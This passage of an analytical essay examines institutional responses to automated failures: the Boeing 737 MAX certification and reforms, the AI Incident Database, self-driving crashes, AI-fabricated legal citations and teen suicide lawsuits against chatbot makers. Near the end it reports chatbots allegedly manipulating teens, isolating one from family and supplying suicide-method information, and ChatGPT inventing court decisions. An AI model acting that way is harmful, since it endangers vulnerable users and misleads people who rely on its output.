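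The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its tone is harsh, but most of its main facts come from Boeing's e-mails, test records and presentations, and reviews by nonpartisan officials found many of the same weaknesses.

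### How MCAS worked

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It fitted larger engines to a 1960s design and had to mount them further forward and higher than before. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was already high, the new engines tended to push the nose up further. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose back down.

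MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a high reading while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. A crew that undid only part of each movement would find it harder each time to hold the nose up.

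Pilots could stop MCAS from pushing the nose down with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's motor, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the motor from pushing the nose down. Boeing bypassed that safeguard for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling back. As a result, the MAX depended on software much as the Therac-25 had.

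A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped. It was supposed to be standard, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet because the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, until after the first crash.

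### A stronger system with the same hazard rating

Aviation rules require more protection against failures with worse consequences. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that a single failed sensor could defeat. Boeing gave the lower rating because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, for which FAA guidance allowed four seconds.

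Boeing had evidence against the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found at least six internal Boeing documents that mentioned the test. It found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

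The first version of MCAS worked at high speed and could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees at a time. It needed a second measurement, of the forces on the aircraft, to activate. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed the second measurement. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

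Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Poor communication is a plausible explanation, since even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

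Boeing had a strong reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had agreed in its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, to a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Minutes of a 2013 meeting contain a recommendation to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

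Delegation, which lets a manufacturer's own staff do part of the official safety approval, made this easier. One Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with the 2013 plan. Another asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and nobody passed them to the FAA. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first kept the review of MCAS for itself but later handed final approval back to Boeing. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) states that Boeing also never submitted certification documents on the system's increased power.

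Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other regulators examined the approval in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). They concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, and that Boeing's delegated staff had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN (2019). Panel members did not have to agree, so some findings may be those of a minority, as Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet* (2019) points out. However, Boeing's own 2016 survey supports the finding on pressure, since 39 percent of the delegated staff who replied had felt such pressure.

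The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. This finding is probably the best argument for wider reform, because if an aircraft with a fatal flaw could be certified under the rules, repairing that aircraft would not be enough.

### The months between the crashes

The fault appeared the day before the first crash. On October 28, 2018, mechanics fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX, and MCAS activated on the next flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had used the switches. The next morning, a new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes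 after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to follow the existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves on its own. The FAA had named MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after they asked about it. When American Airlines pilots complained that nobody had told them MCAS existed, a Boeing official replied that the trained pilot was part of the system. Boeing expected to have a fix in about six weeks.

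In early December, the FAA estimated the danger of leaving MCAS unchanged, assuming that 99 of every 100 pilots would respond correctly. It projected that a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. Staff presented the estimate to a review board on December 11. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair expected by July 2019.

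Only a few hundred MAX aircraft would fly before July, so the same accident rate implied perhaps a few percent chance of a crash in that time. That is high for a modern airliner, but an official could see it as tolerable for a few months, which makes the decision easier to understand.

The weak point was the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to the fault. By December two crews were known to have faced it. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot's help. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they should have cast serious doubt on that figure. The emergency directive depended on the same assumption, so it provided little independent protection.

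Over the winter, the FAA and Boeing came to treat the crash as an exception. In January Boeing proposed the least demanding level of training on MCAS, which pilots could complete by reading. A draft FAA review dated February 8 found no violation of the rules. On February 14 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, and other officials told the House committee's leaders that the accident was a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes.

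Vaughan's normalization of deviance explains only part of this. At NASA, shuttles kept returning safely with damaged O-rings, whereas the FAA had already seen 189 people die. The FAA also required a redesign from the start, so it never accepted the fault as permanent. But it did treat relying on pilots to catch a machine's error as normal. Bahrami later told investigators that the single sensor and the unassessed redesign had raised no serious red flags, because pilot intervention was part of the cockpit's design philosophy.

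The FAA's defenders can reasonably argue that it followed its usual practice. Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, argued that the agency had believed the directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. The inspector general later found that the FAA's response followed its process for assessing risk after an accident, HSToday reports. But the inspector general also criticised that process. Shepardson reports for Reuters that the FAA had not updated it in over a decade and lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

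### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated four times. The crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored power to the trim motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US investigators later argued that the crew had contributed to the crash by leaving the engines at take-off power. That may be true, but it also suggests that the FAA's directive was harder to follow than its simple wording implied.

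China grounded the MAX the next day, March 11. By the end of March 12, regulators in Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Oman, Britain, France, Germany and Ireland had done the same, and the European Union had followed. Canada grounded it on the morning of March 13. The United States, which other countries normally followed on the safety of American aircraft, grounded the MAX that afternoon.

The FAA said it was waiting for data, and on the evening of March 12 it announced that its review provided no basis for a grounding. The same day, according to Shepardson, an FAA engineer had drafted a preliminary analysis that put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline. Flying reports that other engineers recommended grounding the aircraft but senior officials overruled them. Bahrami changed position on March 13, when Boeing showed that the two flight paths were similar and that wreckage indicated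 the flaps had been up, which MCAS required in order to activate.

Grounding the 737 MAX for a few days would have done far less harm than a third crash, and the brand-new model had already crashed twice in similar circumstances. Waiting for proof of a fault can be sensible when a mistaken grounding would be costly, but regulators abroad, who had the same incomplete evidence, grounded this aircraft until it could be shown to be safe.

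### Repairing the aircraft

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and allowed it to fly again on November 18, 2020. FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues it addressed.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The software compares both and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly on a false reading | It activates once for each high-angle event |
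| Repeated movements could overpower the crew | Pilots can always counter MCAS by pulling back on the column |
| The sensor-disagreement warning did not work on most aircraft | It works on every MAX |
| Pilots had no description of MCAS and no simulator training on it | Manuals describe it, and pilots must practise in a simulator |

Other countries no longer relied solely on the FAA's assessment. Transport Canada (2020) ran its own flight tests and planned to issue its own orders on design changes and crew training in January 2021.

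Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded from whistleblowers' accounts that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots responded to an MCAS failure. If so, the company interfered with the evidence for the assumption that had already failed, that pilots would respond quickly enough. The repaired design is more reassuring than those tests because it no longer depends on pilots responding quickly to one bad sensor.

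No further MCAS crash has been recorded in six years, even though the fleet is much larger. The new software still counts as a patch on the four-step scale because it made one model safer without changing how the FAA would judge the next one.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress addressed that problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020.

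| Subject | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Delegation | The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers. It may not delegate findings on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about pilots. Managers face penalties for interfering with delegated staff |
| Disclosure | Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Pilots' manuals must describe such systems |
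| Human factors | The FAA must re-examine how quickly and how well it expects pilots to respond, and revise its safety assessments accordingly |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection that covered airline workers now extends to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers |

These provisions closely match the failures. The disclosure rule would have required Boeing to report the stronger version of MCAS and made it illegal to remove the system from the manual. Boeing would also have found it much harder to keep the 2012 simulator test inside the company.

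The Act did not abolish delegation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA was defending its own practice and may well have overstated the cost, but manufacturers employ most of the people who understand a new aircraft in detail. Keeping delegation while limiting what the FAA may hand over seems a defensible compromise, provided the FAA has enough specialists to review the work it keeps.

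Putting the Act into practice has been slow. In April 2024 the FAA required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, formal programs for finding and reducing hazards. That August it revised its standards for safety assessments. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website still listed two as open in June 2026.

The two remaining issues are both important. One is the Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer certify a new version of an old model without meeting every current standard. The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft certified in 1967. The other involves the FAA group that decides on pilot training, which had approved removing MCAS from the manual.

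### The deadline Congress waived

From December 27, 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without a central system that ranks warnings by urgency and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. Both crews had faced a confusing mass of warnings. Most modern airliners have such a system, but the 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one. The FAA had excused the MAX from having one on grounds of cost and practicality.

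Two versions, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived. Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions are safer with the same cockpit in each. Relatives of the victims opposed an exemption. Congress granted one that December but required Boeing to give the whole MAX fleet an additional check on the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

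The families had good reason to object, because the waiver favoured the company whose aircraft had prompted the rule. But Boeing's argument about a common cockpit had some merit. A strict deadline would have changed only the new versions, while the waiver's conditions also cover the hundreds of MAX aircraft already flying. The compromise may prove safer for passengers on those aircraft than the original rule.

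The conditions depended on certification of the MAX 10, which took almost four years. The FAA granted it in October 2026, triggering the new requirements across the fleet, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Newly built aircraft must comply after one year and all others after three.

### The door plug and the expert panel

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after take-off. Nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the panel for a repair, kept no record of removing it, and put it back without its four bolts. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA for not dealing with repeated record-keeping faults.

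MCAS played no part in this accident. The 2020 Act dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs, whereas the missing bolts were a production failure. The accident therefore showed how narrowly Congress had learned from the crashes, though it did not prove that the Act had failed. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, had warned that schedule pressure there was harming quality and safety, and the House Transportation Committee had published his warnings in 2020.

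An expert panel created by the Act reported on Boeing's safety culture seven weeks after the door-plug failure. It had started work the previous year, before the failure. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised its delegated staff to reduce the chance of retaliation, but the panel thought some opportunities for it remained. The panel made 53 recommendations but could not enforce them. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan.

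A later case supported the panel's concern. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug failure. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated representative to approve a MAX that the representative considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The Act was meant to stop this kind of interference. The case suggests that the FAA was willing to penalize it, though the proposed fine is small for a company that sells aircraft for tens of millions of dollars each.

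### The end of the criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by concealing information about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The department prosecuted only one individual, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

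The door plug blew off two days before the agreement's term ended. In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms in December 2024. In May 2025 the department instead agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programs.

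Many relatives wanted a public trial and individual accountability, and argued that the department was letting Boeing pay to avoid prosecution. The department replied that a trial was uncertain and that the agreement secured money and improvements immediately. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 but said he did not think the agreement served the public interest. Families asked an appeals court to intervene.

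The prosecution added little lasting control. It imposed obligations only on Boeing, for a few years, and ended without a conviction of the company or a trial that might have tested what its executives knew. The threat of prosecution probably gave Boeing some reason to improve its compliance, but the FAA's power over production affected its business more directly.

### Production limits and the return of delegated checks

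After the door-plug failure, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing has strong reason to take the cap seriously because it collects much of an aircraft's price on delivery. The FAA later raised the cap in stages, to 47 a month by summer 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). The cap applies only to Boeing, and the FAA can change it without a new law, so it is a useful temporary control but not an industry-wide reform.

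Boeing has also regained some delegated powers. In 2019 the FAA took over the final check each new MAX must pass to be certified to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA performed these checks in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA returned all of them to Boeing. The FAA said that both sides had been reaching similar findings and that its inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production.

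The comparison is decent but not conclusive evidence, because Boeing's staff knew the FAA would compare their results with its own, and they may become less strict once the comparison ends. Still, if the FAA does move its inspectors to the assembly line, that would be an improvement, because it is better to find a missing bolt during assembly than in a finished aircraft.

These final checks differ from the delegated design approvals that let MCAS through. In 2018, an inspector who compared a finished MAX with its approved design would have passed MCAS, because the flaw was in the design. Returning the checks therefore did not repeal the 2020 reforms.

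The FAA's recent design approvals suggest that those reforms have had some effect. It certified the MAX 7 only in August 2026, after new requirements under the Act had significantly prolonged the process, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). Boeing also had to correct an engine anti-icing system that could overheat, so the Act does not account for the whole delay. A slow approval is not necessarily a careful one, but Boeing evidently could not get its new versions certified under the old rules. It also cannot expand production freely. Johnsson and Ostrower report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026) that the company must still complete an FAA audit before it delivers aircraft from a new 737 line.

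The Act is an industry-wide rule with a fair chance of becoming a lasting reform. It has been in force for almost six years and has affected decisions, but the Changed Product Rule has not been revised, and Congress has already waived one deadline under commercial pressure. Another deadline falls in October 2029, when airlines may no longer fly any MAX that lacks the added angle-of-attack check. By then many more of these aircraft will be in service, and grounding those without the check would be expensive.

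## What happened after incidents in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database lists the two 737 MAX crashes as Incident 3. The entry is unusual because several official inquiries and an act of Congress followed the crashes. Most entries are based on a few news articles rather than a published investigation, and they probably better reflect what usually happens after an automated system fails.

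### How a news story becomes an entry

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the database in late 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) uses aviation as its model. Airlines and investigators share records of accidents and lesser incidents, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor also borrowed from computer security, where each publicly known software flaw gets a number that everyone can cite. AI developers had no such shared records, and McGregor argued that they kept repeating each other's mistakes as a result. With the database, a manager planning a video service for children, for example, should be able to find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat.

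Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or official notice to the database. Editors then decide whether it describes a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. Under Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the usual test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

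The AI Incident Database gives each event one number, however many articles cover it. If a lawsuit, recall or fine follows, editors add it to the existing entry. They can file a separate event as a "variant" of an earlier one if the same system caused similar harm in a similar way. But they may also give such an event its own entry, for instance to keep different victims or places distinct, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often a failure recurs.

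Under the AI Incident Database's rule for near misses, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. That is reasonable for a catalogue of harm, but it means that a control that works usually leaves no entry. A database of trading failures built on the same rule would omit most of the pauses that the US price bands trigger. The AI Incident Database can therefore show that a failure recurred, but it is much less useful for showing that a reform succeeded.

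### What the numbers can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,460 in April 2026. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on its home page was number 1828. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann interprets an earlier surge in incidents as a sign that efforts to prevent harm may be falling short.

That may be true, but the growth is weak evidence for it. More people use AI every year, and the editors' interests shape the collection. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes adding 148 entries between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo because Atherton had noticed fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press.

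Other catalogues give very different totals. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to sort news stories, and its monitor held 9,218 incidents when the AI Incident Database held 1,460. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that the OECD's method can split one event into several when articles appear weeks apart. Even in the aviation model, NASA warns that reports to its voluntary system cannot show how often problems occur, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes.

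The database also seldom reveals causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers and the firms using their systems have the detailed records. McGregor modeled the database on aviation's archive, but a nonprofit has no legal power to demand such records, as aviation investigators do.

McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute anyway. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concedes that this has not happened as he hoped and blames fear of lawsuits, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a company's frank internal account of a failure against it. He now advises companies to collect incidents privately and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This is realistic and could make individual products safer. But it gives up the original aim of letting other companies learn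 from incidents, and it would mostly produce patches on the four-step scale.

### One study of what came next

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) provides the best evidence on what followed incidents in the AI Incident Database. It covers all 962 incidents in the March 2025 copy, along with 4,743 reports. Since 2023 the database's editors had been tagging official responses, public statements in which a developer or user of the system acknowledges the incident. Only 48 incidents, or 5 percent, had any report with this tag.

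Most of the tags were also wrong. Of the 163 tagged reports, only five were official responses from a responsible organisation. The rest recorded reactions from victims, legislators and others, or companies' replies to journalists or regulators. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a 2016 chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. These organisations promised to learn from the incident but did not say what they would do differently.

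Some of these 95 percent may have led to changes that the database doesn't record. Companies often repair a product without announcing it, and a later law or recall appears in the database only if someone submits a report of it. The study is better evidence that companies rarely explain their failures in public, which makes it hard for others to learn from them.

Richards and colleagues also found that reactions did not depend on having someone to blame. Nobody could identify the system's developer or user in 9.4 percent of all incidents, but these made up 29 percent of the incidents with tagged responses. Most involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). In one 2023 case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised, one victim lobbied in Washington, and state legislators promised a new law.

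New Jersey made such deepfakes a crime in April 2025. A month later the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. The Westfield case was one of several behind the campaign for these laws. The federal act applies across the industry, and prosecutors are already using it in two cases listed in Atherton's roundup.

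### The Tempe crash

Self-driving car crashes are an exception to the lack of investigation, because the NTSB can examine road crashes as well as air accidents. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a further second, a delay Uber had added to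 avoid braking for false alarms.

The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever the car was driving itself. Like the maker of the Therac-25, Uber had removed an independent safeguard and left a person as the backup. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and also faulted Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

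Uber changed its software and test procedures, then sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

After a thorough public investigation of the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing automated vehicles on public roads. But NHTSA left these assessments voluntary, so the federal response was little more than a limited fix.

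### Cruise and the crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within a day of learning about them. The Tempe crash was part of the background, but NHTSA was also worried about driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake but require the driver to keep watching the road. Richards and colleagues counted 41 database entries about Tesla crashes, several of them into parked emergency vehicles.

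A serious crash soon tested the order. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. In meetings with regulators, staff played a video and let it "speak for itself", according to a review by lawyers Cruise hired, but a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company recalled 950 cars to correct the software. In late 2024, it paid federal penalties of $1.5 million for incomplete reports and $500,000 for a false one. That December,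 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

The penalties were trivial for General Motors, and losing the California permits did far more damage. But the order requiring crash reports still mattered, because without it NHTSA would have had no report to check and the omission would not have been an offence.

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 changes gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Companies also no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes if the only trigger for a report was that a vehicle needed towing. The longer deadline does little harm, since the reports are mainly useful for finding patterns. Losing the towing cases matters more because driver assistance is in far more cars than full self-driving, and minor crashes can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

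New failures keep appearing in the database. Atherton lists reports from 2026 that taxis run by Waymo, the largest US operator, obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, drove into closed freeway construction zones and entered a flooded road in San Antonio. These reports are weak evidence of normalization, because the failures differ from one another and a growing fleet can have more mishaps even if each car becomes safer. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, but outsiders can check much of it because the order requires companies to disclose their crashes.

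The reporting order applies to the whole industry, and NHTSA has enforced and revised it, but it only requires companies to describe crashes and sets no safety standard for the cars. Because it rests on NHTSA's power to investigate and is not a formal regulation, it is also fairly easy to weaken. It would come closer to lasting reform if NHTSA turned it into a regulation, or used the reports to set a standard that cars must meet before they carry passengers without a driver. Further cuts to what companies must report would make lasting reform less likely.

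### Invented court citations

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca. The brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed what they said were the texts, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that Mata's lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

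The story spread around the world, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Willison (2025), a software developer, recalls expecting the story to "inoculate" them against it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public tracker of such cases in April 2025. It listed 116 by late May and 712 by December, and Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported five or six new ones a day. The total reached 2,334 in November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

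Charlotin's tracker, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. It includes cases that ended with only a warning, and most of the people involved were representing themselves.

As at Knight Capital, the rule already existed. Rule 11 of the federal court rules makes lawyers responsible for the contents of any filing they sign, whatever tool produced them. Courts mostly had to decide how severely to punish violations, and the penalties varied widely.

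| Case | Date of decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* | November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest on probation |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest US amount involving a lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer and a six-month suspension from practice before the court |

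The large awards are exceptions. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the tracker's 587 US entries involving lawyers (Vaquill, 2026). Only 158 recorded a penalty or fee award in dollars, and the median amount was $3,000. Professional sanctions were recorded in 116 entries. Many law firms could treat $3,000 as a routine expense, although a public reprimand may hurt a lawyer more than the money.

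Judges raised penalties after finding that lighter ones had not deterred people, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), but the paper calls sanctions reactive and uneven. Some courts have also written new rules. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas has proposed a similar rule. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule but declined to adopt it.

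### Normalization or slow control?

For most of 2025, there was strong evidence that the problem was becoming accepted as normal. The profession knew about it, it kept growing, and penalties were typically small. Even Charlotin does not consider it a major problem. He told Robert that there were not many cases, all things considered. US courts handle millions of cases a year.

In 2026, however, the number of cases fell. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. The latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, but the decline began early in the year. Meanwhile, people were using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80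 percent a year earlier.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) is more pessimistic and says that the number of cases keeps growing. It relies on the tracker's total, which rises with every new case even when new cases become rarer. It also cites research that found no consistent decline in invented citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models. But the worst recent performer it names, GPT-5.1, dates from late 2025, so the research is weak evidence about the models lawyers used later in 2026.

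Charlotin attributes the decline in these failures more to better AI models and tools than to stricter courts. Both explanations are plausible because the harsher sanctions and the better models arrived at about the same time. The cause matters because improvements in the product could be lost if people switch to a cheap tool that lacks them, while a court rule would still apply.

The courts are limiting this failure case by case and have not come to accept it as normal. They have an advantage that few victims of AI failures share, because the opposing side has both the skill and a strong motive to expose a fake citation. But this way of catching errors makes other people do the checking. It also works less well when both sides lack lawyers, or when a false quotation is attributed to a real case. In one of Atherton's entries, an Indian tribunal itself reportedly relied on invented precedents.

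On the four-step scale, this is an old industry-wide rule with uneven enforcement. Courts lack a control that acts before a judge reads the brief. Their filing systems could automatically check whether each cited case exists, much as a broker's system should check an order before it reaches the exchange. Hicks's employer, the nonprofit Free Law Project, already offers free tools for checking citations. If courts widely adopted such checks and the number of cases involving fabricated citations stayed low as AI use grew, that would be good evidence of lasting reform. A rebound in these cases, with judges still imposing fines of a few thousand dollars, would suggest normalization.

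### Chatbots and young people's suicides

It is easy to check whether a citation is fake, but very hard to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that the app had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship.

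Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had given him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denied responsibility, though it had acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI then introduced parental controls in September 2025. That November, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which removed the app's main feature for them. Character.AI's change went much further than a new warning message, but both changes were patches because each bound only the company that made it. They also depend on knowing a user's age, which a teenager may lie about.

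The lawsuits had some effect even without a verdict. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. Companies could no longer assume that courts would treat a chatbot's output as protected speech and dismiss such cases early. In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. As in the Therac-25 cases, the settlements compensate the families but mean that no trial will examine what the company knew.

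The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page includes the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene. He died after OpenAI made its changes, but one disputed case is not enough to judge whether they work.

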